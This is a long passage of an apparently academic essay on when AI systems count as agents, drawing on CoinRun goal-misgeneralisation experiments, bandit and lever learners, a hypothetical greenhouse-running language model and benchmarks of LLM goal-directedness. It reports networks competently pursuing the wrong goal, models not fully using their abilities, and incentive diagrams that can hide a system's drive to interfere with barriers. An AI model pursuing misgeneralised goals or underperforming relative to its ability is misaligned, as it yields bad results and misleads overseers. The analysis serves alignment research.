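In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what a frozen policy does when its environment no longer matches its training. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a program generates the levels. The character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, they put it in a random place that the character could reach.

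The trained network still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the network's abilities carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal was the wrong one. They also tested whether it was heading for the wall or just moving right, and found more evidence for moving right.

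In a similar experiment in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The network got the coin in 59% of them. A crude program that only moves right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way, so the network's score doesn't show that it usually went for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the network did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. In one level, the network kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

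| What played the test levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Network after ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, aiming at the average of two candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose between the two goals | 71.70% |

ACE is a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, where some of the team worked. It lets the network keep learning in the new levels without telling it when it has scored. It first collects pictures from 50 of these levels and compares them with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It then produces two guesses at what the reward was for, in this case "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". A person can choose between the guesses by looking at a sample picture for each, and the network then trains for another 100,000 steps on the chosen goal.

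Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as a more than fourfold improvement, but they are comparing gains over the crude program (16.2 percentage points against 3.6). The share of levels in which the network missed the coin fell from 41% to 28%, which is useful but far from solving the problem. The improvement came from changing the weights again, so it is not evidence that the original frozen policy could adapt.

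Other experiments changed the training itself. They are close to the test that the adaptation criterion requires, with the training process as the candidate agent. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the network went for the coin much more reliably in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and reported that a network trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to get them wherever they were. In both cases the change lasted throughout training and caused it to produce a different policy.

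The response can be slow, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner, the mouse learned to go to that corner, and it still went there in the test when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained it with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, although going straight to the cheese would presumably have earned more reward. Real training does not always move straight to the best policy, although the theorem about discovering agents assumes that it does. An experimenter who tried only a small region might therefore see no response.

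Moving the coin after training gives good evidence about which goal a network appears to have learned, but it does not show whether the network is an agent in the sense of Kenton and colleagues. A network that had learned to go to the coin would pass this test without changing its rule, because it could see where the coin was. If an experimenter made the coin subtract 10 points, the frozen network would go on collecting coins, just as the thermostat went on running a heater that cooled the room.

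### The system that people actually use

An obvious objection is that training is over by the time anyone uses the network. The network drives the car or plays the game, yet a theory meant to help with safety seems to deny that it is an agent. Langosco and colleagues do treat it as goal-directed. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation uses the Bayesian test of agent against device, which their co-author Laurent Orseau helped to devise. A policy meets the definition if it earns little reward in the new environment and the test, on average, favours an agent over a device. They ran the test only in a small grid world. For the coin game, they settled for finding a plausible goal that fitted the network's behaviour.

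The difference between a wrong goal and incompetence matters in practice. A network that has lost its abilities can cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad results. This is true even if the network would never revise its policy, so failing the adaptation test is not a sign that a system is safe.

Kenton and colleagues reply, as they do for the thermostat, that much of the system's goal-directedness comes from the process that created it. The network crosses gaps because doing so earned points during training. Their reply is correct, so the criterion does not leave the deployed network out of the analysis.

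The analysis then finds the goal of the training process, which may differ from the network's goal. An analyst who ran the causal procedure on the training process in the coin game would correctly find that its goal was the points. If she moved the coin to the left-hand end throughout training, the network would learn to go left. If the points no longer depended on what the network did, training would have nothing to respond to. But these results would not warn her that the network will run past the coin. The training process also met its own standard, because the coin was at the end in every training level and the network did well in those levels.

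In another experiment, called Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys. The test had twice as many keys as chests, which made many of the keys useless, but the network routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests. In the terms of the causal procedure, keys were only a means for the training process, because a retrained network would have had no reason to pick them up if they had stopped opening chests. The frozen network, however, behaved as though it wanted keys for their own sake.

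Training sometimes does not determine which goal a network will pursue. Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training process did not favour colour over shape, because the target was always both yellow and a line, so an analyst could not have predicted the network's choice from the rewards alone.

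So the reply explains where the network's competence came from, but it can be wrong about where the network will go. An engineer choosing the next batch of training levels needs to know how training responds to changes in those levels, and the verdict of Kenton and colleagues directs attention to that. Someone who has already installed the network needs to know where it will go, and can learn this better by watching the frozen network in a variety of levels. The verdict is still useful to this second person because it implies that a network of this kind will not learn from its failures, so a barrier that stops it once will probably stop it the same way again.

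### How learning between rounds becomes an arrow

A training process can be called an agent, though this may seem odd because it is only a long series of small adjustments. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues derive this result for a very simple learner, a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses one of several arms (as on a row of slot machines) and receives a reward.

Suppose one of two arms pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. The learner has two rounds. In the first, it tosses a coin to choose an arm. Its policy for the second is to choose the same arm if that arm paid out and the other arm if it did not.

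A graph of both rounds has eight variables, because each round has a choice, a reward, a policy and a payout rule, which gives the chance that each arm pays. The choice and reward in round one influence the policy in round two, because the learner uses what happened. The graph therefore has arrows from ordinary variables to a mechanism, which the algorithm for discovering agents does not allow. Kenton and colleagues remove these arrows in two steps.

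The first step is to remove the choice and the reward of round one but keep their effects. If the left arm is better, the learner ends up with the policy "left" 80% of the time, because it either chose left and won (0.5 × 0.8) or chose right and lost (0.5 × 0.8). If the right arm is better, it ends up with "left" only 20% of the time. So the payout rule of round one influences the policy of round two, and with the choice and reward removed, this influence is a direct arrow from one mechanism to another.

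They then merge the two policies into a single variable, and the two payout rules into another. Observing the merged policy means observing the round-two policy, and setting it means setting both policies. The resulting diagram has a policy, a payout rule, a choice that influences a reward, and an arrow from the payout rule to the policy. This arrow represents everything the learner found out between rounds.

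The arrow is also terminal, like the one from the cheese to the mouse's rule. If an experimenter makes both arms give rewards at the same rate, r, the probability that the learner ends up with "left" is 0.5 × r + 0.5 × (1 − r), which is 0.5 for any r. The algorithm therefore labels the choice a decision and the reward a utility.

Merging the payout rules assumes that they are the same in both rounds. If someone swaps the arms after round one, the learner picks the better arm only 20% of the time and wins 32% of the time, compared with 68% without the swap. In the merged graph, the swap is an object-level intervention, a change that the learner had no chance to adapt to. Moving the coin was the same kind of change on a much larger scale. In the version by Armstrong and colleagues, the network trained for 200 million steps with the coin at the end and for none after the coin moved.

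The merged graph also leaves out how the learner explores. The policy in round one affects the policy in round two, because it determines which arm the learner tries. After merging, this effect would be an arrow from the policy to itself, which the formalism does not allow.

### When the learning has settled

Two rounds are enough to show the idea, but most learners make many small adjustments. Ånestrand shows how to turn a graph of such a process into a graph of the behaviour it settles into. He keeps the arrows from ordinary variables to policies, which he calls update edges. In his main example, a program chooses between two actions after seeing a signal that can be 0 or 1. After each choice, it raises the probability of repeating that action in the same situation by 0.05 if it received a reward and lowers it by 0.05 if it did not.

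He then asks which combinations of policy and surroundings are stable, meaning that the policy no longer changes and the probabilities in the rest of the system stay constant. The resulting model covers every combination the system could settle into, rather than its state at a particular moment. He concludes that such models, and perhaps the game graphs that Kenton and colleagues use, are useful for predicting the physical universe but do not represent anything one could find in it.

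In some versions of his example, the program's own choices prevent it from learning the whole task. Once it finds the best action for one value of the signal, that action keeps the signal at that value. The program gets no more practice with the other value, so its rule for that value stays half-learned. Its choices have settled, so an observer who never sees the other value would think it had learned its task. The coin game had a similar gap, though there the engineers caused it by always putting the coin in the same place.

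Ånestrand thinks the speed of change is crucial to agency. If a person often changes his mind completely, it is hard to say what he is trying to achieve, and an observer may do better to treat him as part of the surroundings. A system that never changes is not agentic either. Ånestrand requires the policy to have settled, but adds that an agent should start adapting again if the environment changes. A settled learner and a frozen network therefore look the same until the environment changes.

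He also found that the number of agents can depend on how the modeller sorts the variables. If two programs learn side by side, the modeller can treat both of their rules as policies, or one of them as an ordinary variable. In the second case, one program may settle in some outcomes while the other keeps changing, and then only one looks like an agent. He suggests considering every way of sorting the variables, which would be a lot of work for all but small systems.

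### Two levers and a network that cannot change

A network can change its behaviour even when its weights are fixed. Engineers can include a record of the network's recent actions and rewards in its input, and train it on many episodes in which different actions are rewarded. Once trained, the network can work out which actions are rewarded in each new episode without any change to its weights. Machine-learning researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, and the resulting change in behaviour is in-context adaptation. Something similar happens in language models. The networks in the coin game could not adapt this way because they were feedforward networks, which respond to the current picture with no memory of earlier ones.

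Suppose a network makes 20 pulls per episode, choosing between two levers each time. One lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the better lever varies between episodes. The network's trained weights make it pull each lever three times, then stay with the one that gave more rewards, choosing at random if they tie. On the last pull, it will choose the better lever in 94% of episodes.

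An experimenter now swaps the levers and leaves them swapped for many episodes. Whether the network counts as an agent depends on which variables she includes in her description of the system.

| Variables in the model | Policy when the left lever is better | Policy after the swap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of earlier pulls, last pull, its reward | Stay with the lever that paid more often | Stay with the lever that paid more often | Not an agent |
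| Last pull, its reward | Left in 94% of episodes | Left in 6% of episodes | Agent |

If the model includes the record, the policy is a rule from history to action. The weights determine that rule, so it stays the same after the swap and the network fails the test. If the model includes only the last pull and its reward, the policy is how often the network pulls left, which changes when the levers do. The arrow is also terminal. When both levers give rewards at the same rate, the network pulls left half the time, whatever the rate. So the network passes, although the experimenter has not changed anything inside it.

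Kenton and colleagues also left out the record when they turned the bandit algorithm into an agent. They removed the earlier rounds from the model and kept their effects. If they had left in the first choice and its reward as things the learner observes, the learner's rule would have been "repeat a win, switch after a loss", which never changes.

Every learner has this problem, because every learner follows some fixed higher-order rule. A training program always adjusts the weights by the same method, so it is a fixed rule that turns a history of rewards into a set of weights. On the strict reading, the training process therefore fails the test too, and we could no longer conclude that it is the agent and the frozen network is not. Ånestrand raises the same question about people. If a modeller treats someone's memory as an ordinary variable that affects every decision, he asks, does that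 person's policy ever change, or does it already include how to use each new memory? He suspects that it changes very slowly.

Abel and colleagues think that agency depends on the observer's frame. Their example is a policy that turns each input into an action. One observer can count any change in its output as adaptation, while another can call the policy a fixed function because it always gives the same action for the same input. They cite a theorem from their earlier work that whether any policy is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour one regards as meaningful.

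But if the model includes the whole history, nothing is an agent, so anyone using the criterion has to leave some of the history out. The worry is that the criterion would then count everything that reacts as an agent, including an ordinary thermostat.

It excludes the thermostat. Suppose the experimenter leaves out the thermostat's temperature reading and records only whether the heater is on and how warm the room is afterwards. The heater runs about half the time before the electrician's visit and all the time after it, which looks like a response to the rewiring. But if she vents the heater outdoors, so that it no longer affects the room, and makes the room cold or hot by other means, the thermostat still turns the heater on in the cold and off in the heat. Unlike the lever network, which stopped responding when its pulls no longer mattered, the thermostat responds to the temperature even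 when it has no influence on it, so the arrow is not terminal.

This supports the criterion, but the result is fragile. A second network follows a slightly different rule. It pulls the left lever three times, stays with it if it paid at least twice, and otherwise moves to the right lever for the rest of the episode. This network picks the better lever in about 90% of episodes, nearly as often as the first. But when both levers pay at the same rate, it ends up on the left in 90% of episodes if that rate is 80%, and in only 10% if it is 20%. It still responds to the payout when its choice makes no difference, so it fails the test, as a mouse with the wrong habits would.

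Training must have given the lever network its ability to adapt, and it could do so only because the better lever varied between episodes. If the left lever had been better in every episode, always pulling it would have earned more reward than any rule that sometimes pulled the right lever. The network would probably have learned to do that, just as the other network learned to run to the right.

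A little variation in training can be enough in principle. Suppose the left lever was the better one in 98% of training episodes. An ideal learner would then start each episode with odds of 49 to 1 in favour of left. The better lever pays 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, so each unpaid pull of the left lever divides the odds by 4 and each paid pull multiplies them by 4. Once the unpaid pulls outnumber the paid ones by three, the odds are 49 to 64, and the learner should switch. If left had been better in every training episode, no number of unpaid pulls would make the learner switch.

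Even then, a network adapts only in ways that training rewarded. The network that tries each lever three times has learned that the better lever stays the same within an episode. If the experimenter swaps the levers after the tenth pull, the network will keep pulling the one that used to be better until the episode ends, even as failures accumulate in its input.

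## A language model told that its actions have new effects

The lever network had to pull both levers to find out which one gave a reward. A language model, a neural network that continues text, can often skip this step because somebody can tell it the answer. Its weights are usually frozen too, but one sentence in its prompt can change what it does next.

Suppose a company lets a language model run a greenhouse. In the prompt, the company asks it to keep the soil moist and explains that valve A lets water in and valve B drains it away. The model writes a command, and a computer opens the valve. Then a plumber swaps the pipes, so that A drains water and B lets it in.

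To apply the adaptation criterion, an experimenter has to decide what to count as the action, the effect and the policy. The command is a better choice of action than every word the model writes, because most of the words change nothing in the greenhouse. The effect is what the command does to the soil. The policy is how often the model opens each valve when the soil is dry. She leaves the prompt out of the causal graph because including it, like including the lever network's record of earlier pulls, would turn the policy into a fixed rule.

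### Changing the pipes and describing the change

The experimenter can swap the pipes, tell the model that they have changed, and let it see how moist the soil is after each command. She can do any of these without the others.

| Pipes | What the prompt says about valve A | Moisture readings | What a system that aims at moist soil should open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | It waters | No | A |
| Swapped | It drains | No | B |
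| Swapped | It waters | Yes | A at first, then B |
| Not swapped | It drains | No | B |

A model that is neither told about the change nor given the readings will keep opening A. This isn't evidence that the model isn't an agent, because it had no chance to adapt, just as Mr Jones had none when his neighbour brought the weedkiller.

If the prompt says the pipes have been swapped, the model should open B whether or not they really have been. The experimenter can therefore use descriptions alone, which takes little effort, but she learns only whether the model acts on what people tell it. To learn whether it would notice a change, she has to swap the pipes, leave the old description in the prompt and give the model the readings.

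The description must not tell the model what to do, because any model that follows instructions would switch if told "open B from now on". The sentence "valve A now drains the soil" is a better test, since the model has to combine it with the request for moist soil to choose B. The unrewarded test likewise requires a rat to combine what it has learned about the effects of its actions with what it wants.

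She also needs a control in which the action has no effect, since the model might open the draining valve for a cactus only because "cactus", "dry" and "drain" often occur together in text. She uses some plants that need wet soil and some that need dry soil. While the valves work, the model should open A for tomatoes and B for cacti. She then tells it that neither valve leads anywhere. If it still opens the draining valve for cacti, its choice doesn't depend on what the valve does, and the arrow is not terminal. She should also let it open neither valve, since a model that has to choose may rely on these word associations when it has no better basis for choosing.

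### Experiments that come close

Experiments of 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this design. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt and colleagues, measured how much of its ability a model uses. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with an error of about 10% each time. In a separate task the model only had to estimate the height of one block. From its errors there, Everitt and colleagues simulated the towers it would build if it measured as carefully in the larger task. Its score was

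(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its ability − random result).

If random towers averaged 15 cm, careful ones 18 cm and the model's own 17 cm, the score would be 0.67.

In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

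The experiment did not apply the adaptation criterion, because the effects of the actions never changed. It came closest when the researchers added "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" to Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompt. Taken literally, this describes an action with no effect, and the model's performance fell. Performance rose when they told it to "really go for it". But both phrases also suggest how hard to try, so the model could have performed worse because it was obeying an implied instruction to try less. The greenhouse prompt has to rule out this explanation.

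*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a better match for the control. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model had to fetch a key, and it did so in 100% of runs. When there was a key but no door, the model, with the same weights, picked up the key in 17% of runs. The frozen network in Keys and Chests, by contrast, kept collecting keys it could not use.

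The useless key still had some influence on the model's moves. Of the moves that were not the best available, 75% went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. A model indifferent to the key would presumably collect it in about half. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text about games that keys mean progress.

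This is fairly good evidence that the model's choice depends on what the key does. However, the habit "fetch the key if the map shows a door" would produce the same two figures. An experimenter could test for that habit by leaving the door on the map and telling the model that the door is unlocked or that the key no longer fits.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each task came with two prompts that differed only in the stated consequence of success, such as saving a certain number of lives in one country or another. Judges who had not seen these consequences compared the two pieces of work. A model working for the sake of the outcome should have done better when told that success would bring about the one it preferred. The paper reports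 that the models' preferences did not act as incentives, which its subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap".

A model that always writes as well as it can would also show this gap. Saving lives is a reason to write a good essay whichever country the people live in, so neither prompt gives the model a reason to write a worse one. The test has the same weakness as lowering p from 0.75 to 0.6 for the mouse. A better test would use a consequence the model would rather prevent, because the best policy would then be to do the task badly or refuse it.

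### When nobody says what has changed

Researchers have also changed the rules without describing the change. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), the model explores an environment, then learns from the prompt that one rule will differ, but not which one. It has to press a button when it detects the change, and it loses marks for pressing too soon.

Language models are usually not told when their actions have new effects. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes the rules while a model is working on a task. Scores were 6.2% higher on average when the rules stayed constant, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the largest gain, at 14.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol barely gained from constant rules because it already did nearly as well when they changed. The weakest models gained less than 1% because they could not learn even constant rules. A small difference between the two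 scores therefore doesn't by itself show that a model adapts well.

The models were much better at using evidence than at gathering it. When the researchers supplied the evidence, six of the seven improved, four of them by more than 15 points. A model that fails to notice swapped pipes may therefore be able to respond to the swap but may not have tried the other valve, like the mouse that never goes left.

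*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) resembles the greenhouse example even more closely. Models had to work out what tools did without helpful names, and the tools' functions later changed. Some models kept relying on what they had learned before the change, and others tried every possibility in turn. They seldom used what they already knew to work out the new arrangement, whereas a person who found that A now drains would guess that B now waters.

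*EvoBelief* (2026) adds a procedure for testing and storing rules about the surroundings. The system must reach a box in an environment with two rooms, a locked door and three keys. Halfway through 40 episodes, the key that opens the door changes. The system solved 69.6% of the episodes, while a version whose picture of the world was fixed solved 1.3%.

Adapting to the switch cannot explain all of that difference. If the frozen version had been right until the switch, it should have solved about half the episodes. It probably failed from the start, because some tasks also had hidden conditions that it did not expect. The researchers then scrambled the names of the colours and rooms, and the system still solved 80.8%. This is useful evidence that it relied on the effects of its actions rather than the words' usual associations.

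### What a system must have learned to cope with many changes

A model that opens B after reading one sentence has adapted to one change. Richens and Everitt (2024) studied systems that adapt to many. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, they proved that if a system's regret (here, the shortfall in its average result) stays low under a large enough set of changes to its environment, the system must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

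The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The system copes with every change in a large family. Somebody may fix, shift or flip the value of any variable in the environment, or choose among such changes at random.
- The system learns what the change is. This makes its task easier, so whatever it needs to know for described changes it also needs for changes that it has to discover.
- No single policy is best in every version of the environment.
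- The system's decision affects its result, but does not affect any of the other variables that the result depends on.
- The person recovering the causal model knows which variables there are and what the system is aiming at.

The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the system's decisions. Richens and Everitt use a doctor as an example; the numbers here are invented. A painkiller does 3 units of good to a patient with inflammation and 1 unit of harm to a patient without it. An observer wants to know what share of patients, p, still have inflammation after somebody has cured their infections. The painkiller's average benefit to these patients is 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1.

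The observer describes a series of wards to the doctor. In each ward a share q of the patients have had their infections cured, and the rest certainly have no inflammation. The average benefit in the ward is

q(4p − 1) − (1 − q).

At q = 0 the doctor should withhold the drug. The observer raises q until the doctor starts to prescribe it. If the doctor starts at q = 0.625, the benefit is zero at that value, so 4p − 1 = 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6, and p = 0.4. The observer then replaces the cured patients with deliberately infected ones. If the doctor now switches at q = 0.3125, p is 0.8. The observer has learned from the doctor's prescriptions, without examining a patient, that infection raises the chance of inflammation from 0.4 to 0.8.

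An imperfect doctor reveals less, because one who tolerates a loss of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, which puts the first estimate of p between 0.36 and 0.44. The observer could miss an influence smaller than this margin. Richens and Everitt prove that the errors grow in proportion to regret when regret is small.

They also tried the method on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The decision-maker picked at random whenever the worse option was within the regret bound. With the bound at 30% of the difference between the two options before any change, the method found the right direction of cause in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation computed the best decisions from the true environment, so the experiment shows that an observer can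 extract a causal model from fairly careless decisions, but not that any trained network contains one.

### What the theorem implies for a system that passes

The theorem implies nothing about most systems that pass the adaptation test, because they cope with too few changes. The controller that checks its own heater adapts to swapped wires and little else. A language model that has responded correctly to one described swap has shown that it can handle that swap, but a sceptic could still expect it to fail if told about a leak.

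The theorem's more useful implication is that a system that has not learned the causes in its environment will do badly under some change. Suppose a model has learned from old records that the greenhouse is humid whenever the fan is off. The records do not show whether the fan dries the air or a humidity sensor turns the fan on. If somebody jams the fan, the model can only guess what will happen to the humidity.

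"Learned" is also used narrowly here to mean that an observer could work out the causal model from the system's decisions. A huge table listing the best decision for every possible change would meet this condition without reasoning about causes, so other evidence is needed to show whether a system plans.

The assumption about decisions is a problem for a test that changes the effects of a system's actions, though redescribing the situation sometimes avoids it. For example, where the cheese lies and whether the mouse slips do not depend on which way the mouse sets off, so its result can be written in terms of those two facts and its choice. This is much harder for a model that waters a greenhouse every day, because today's command affects the soil it will find tomorrow. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such cases, but they did not prove it.

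Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result that does cover actions with lasting effects. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The system receives goals made up of several steps, such as "wet the soil, then open the window, then close it", and the theorem concerns how often it succeeds compared with the best possible system. Suppose its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible one for all goals of up to n steps. An observer can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

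√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The observer offers the system a choice between two goals that exclude each other. For example, she could let it choose between making valve A wet the soil at most 30 times in 100 openings and making it do so more than 30 times. The system's choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and she can narrow down P by varying the number.

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of 10 steps and 0.075 for goals of 100 steps. For goals of 1,000 steps, the error is at most about 0.07 even if the system succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one.

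Richens and colleagues proved that a system that pursues only immediate results can be optimal even when these probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. They also tested the method on systems trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These systems failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was low and fell as the systems mastered longer goals.

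Their proof assumes that the system sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this assumption, which matters for a model that runs a greenhouse from a few moisture readings.

The 2024 theorem is still more relevant to the adaptation criterion, because coping with new environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. The model with the fan could pursue any goal in an undisturbed greenhouse if it knew how the fan and the humidity change together. It needs to know which one causes the other only when somebody jams the fan.

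A system can also have a wrong picture of its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B. The reconstructed map showed roughly where the model and its goal were but was vague about walls. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. If the reconstruction matches the model's own picture of the grid, a model that seems not to adapt may be responding sensibly to a world it has misread. The evidence is only suggestive, since altering the activity at single layers did not change the model's behavior.

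### The model, its tools or its character

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) attribute "functional agency" to AI systems that meet three conditions. A system must be able to choose actions that further an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes, so that it does at least as well as before. Kenton and colleagues require only the last condition. Miehling and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree, and rate several systems on each condition.

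| System | Choosing actions | Representing outcomes | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the current reading | Not at all | Not at all |
| Robotic gripper | Uses an estimate of the object's position | Effects of its own movements | Adjusts its parameters after success or failure |
| Language model | Uses the conversation so far | Correlations between prompts and replies | Adjusts to the context |
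| Person | Uses flexible knowledge and beliefs | Imagined alternatives | Reflects on how it learns and revises it |

The rating seems too low for at least some language models. By the 2024 theorem, a model that reliably chose the right valve under every described change could not be relying on correlations alone. The experiments don't show that any model is this reliable, but the rating can still be tested. The ranking of ways to adapt is also debatable. It puts a gripper that adjusts its parameters above a model that adjusts to its context, although the gripper may need many failed grasps to adapt and the model may need only one sentence.

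Miehling and colleagues treat the agent as a language model together with its tools. This makes sense for the greenhouse, because the model could not affect the soil without the valves. It also fits EvoBelief's results. When the researchers removed either the experiments or the stored rules, the system did no better than its initial assumptions allowed. The ability to adapt to the new key belonged to the language model together with these additions, so testing the model alone would have missed it.

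A different problem is that the prompt can give a model a character to play. Suppose the company's prompt describes a devoted gardener, and a rival's prompt describes a saboteur who wants the plants to die of thirst. The same weights would probably produce opposite choices. When the experimenter announces that the valves have swapped, both characters should change valves, so both pass the test and both have a goal for the state of the soil. A third prompt might describe a clock that opens valve A at noon whatever happens. With the same weights, the model would then ignore the announcement and fail the test.

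The test result therefore applies to the model with a particular prompt, just as the rat's result applied to one behaviour at one stage of its training. An engineer who has tested a model prompted to act as a gardener knows little about how it would do when prompted to act as a saboteur, and a model that fails the test when prompted to act as a clock may still be able to adapt under another prompt.

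Some tendencies seem to come from the model itself. Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, and in largely the same order for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. They took this as a sign that a model's willingness to use its abilities is fairly stable. But they measured only how well each model pursued the goal in its prompt, not whether it had goals of its own. Such a measurement could miss behavior like collecting the useless key, which nothing in the task gave the model a reason to do. An experimenter could look for more such cases by offering the gardener, the saboteur and the clock the same key and seeing which of them picked it up.

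## A thermometer and its blueprint: how the choice of variables changes the verdict

The lever network passed the test only when the modeller left out the record of its earlier pulls, and the greenhouse experimenter had to leave out the prompt. Kenton and colleagues treat such results as normal. Under their procedure, whether a variable is a decision, a goal or neither depends on the other variables in the model. Their example has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's reading is correct.

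The measurements in this example are invented. The liquid in the tube rises 1.8 mm for every degree Celsius, which is 1 mm for every degree Fahrenheit. On the blueprint, a designer writes the distance between the degree marks, and a workshop builds the thermometer from the blueprint. The customers use Celsius, so he writes "1.8".

A modeller who includes all three variables will find that the designer's rule responds to two changes. The designer will write "0.18" if the workshop starts to read his numbers as centimetres, and "1.0" if the customers switch to Fahrenheit. If the modeller then makes every reading correct whatever the thermometer is like, perhaps by having a clerk correct the errors, the designer no longer has a reason to care how the workshop reads his numbers, so the thermometer was only a means. If the workshop ignores the blueprint, he has no reason to care about the customers'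 scale either. The blueprint is therefore the decision and the correct reading is the goal.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If another modeller leaves out the blueprint, she will find that the factory makes a different thermometer when the customers change their scale, so in her model the thermometer is the decision. If a third modeller leaves out the reading, she will see the designer adjust his numbers to the workshop's habits so that the marks stay 1.8 mm apart. Nothing in her model comes after the thermometer, so it is the goal.

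Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction here, because the thermometer's mechanism depends on which variables the model includes. When the blueprint is included, the mechanism is how the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer. This mechanism does not respond to the customers' scale, because a workshop that receives "1.8" always builds marks 1.8 mm apart. When the blueprint is left out, the mechanism is the kind of thermometer the factory produces, which depends on the designer. In general, if a modeller leaves out a goal, the variables that directly influence it become the goals, and if she leaves out a decision, the variables it directly influences become the decisions.

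Calling a thermometer a decision means only that somebody chose what kind of thermometer to make. All three models describe the same designer, but they are not equally useful. The third modeller believes that the designer wants marks 1.8 mm apart. When the customers switch to Fahrenheit, she will see his goal change, and nothing in her model will explain why.

### An actor that follows a critic

Leaving out variables can also change the number of agents. In the learning system that Paul Christiano asked about, an actor chooses actions on the advice of a critic. Suppose the actor steers a delivery van and can take the north road or the south road. The road determines the state in which the parcels arrive, and the state determines the reward, which is 8 for north and 5 for south. Write Q(A) for the reward that the critic predicts for action A, and R for the reward that arrives. Kenton and colleagues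 give the actor the utility

Y = Q(A)

and the critic the utility

W = −(R − Y)².

So the actor does better when the critic's prediction for the road it chooses is higher, and the critic does better when that prediction is more accurate. With predictions of 8 and 5, the actor goes north and the critic's utility is 0, the highest possible.

Now the north road floods and its reward falls to 3. If the experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor still goes north, because the critic predicts 8 for north and 5 for south. The critic's utility falls to −(3 − 8)² = −25. If the experimenter lets the critic adapt, it lowers its prediction for north to 3 and the actor goes south. The critic's rule responds directly to the state of the roads, while the actor's rule responds only to the critic. The terminal arrows run from Y to the actor's rule and from W to the critic's rule, so the procedure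 finds two agents with different goals.

The mistaken diagram shows only the critic as an agent and treats the actor's choice as a chance variable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an "instrumental control incentive", which exists when an agent can influence its utility by way of some other variable. To look for one, an analyst checks whether that variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. The critic's prediction influences Y, which influences W. Neither the state nor the reward lies on this path, so the one-agent diagram seems to show no incentive to influence either. An engineer who trusted the diagram might see no need to check whether the system would interfere with a barrier on the north road.

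Drawing both agents does not solve this. The actor's choice influences Y directly, so the state and the reward are not on the actor's path either. Neither agent, taken separately, has an incentive to influence the state or the reward, although the pair plainly acts to get reward.

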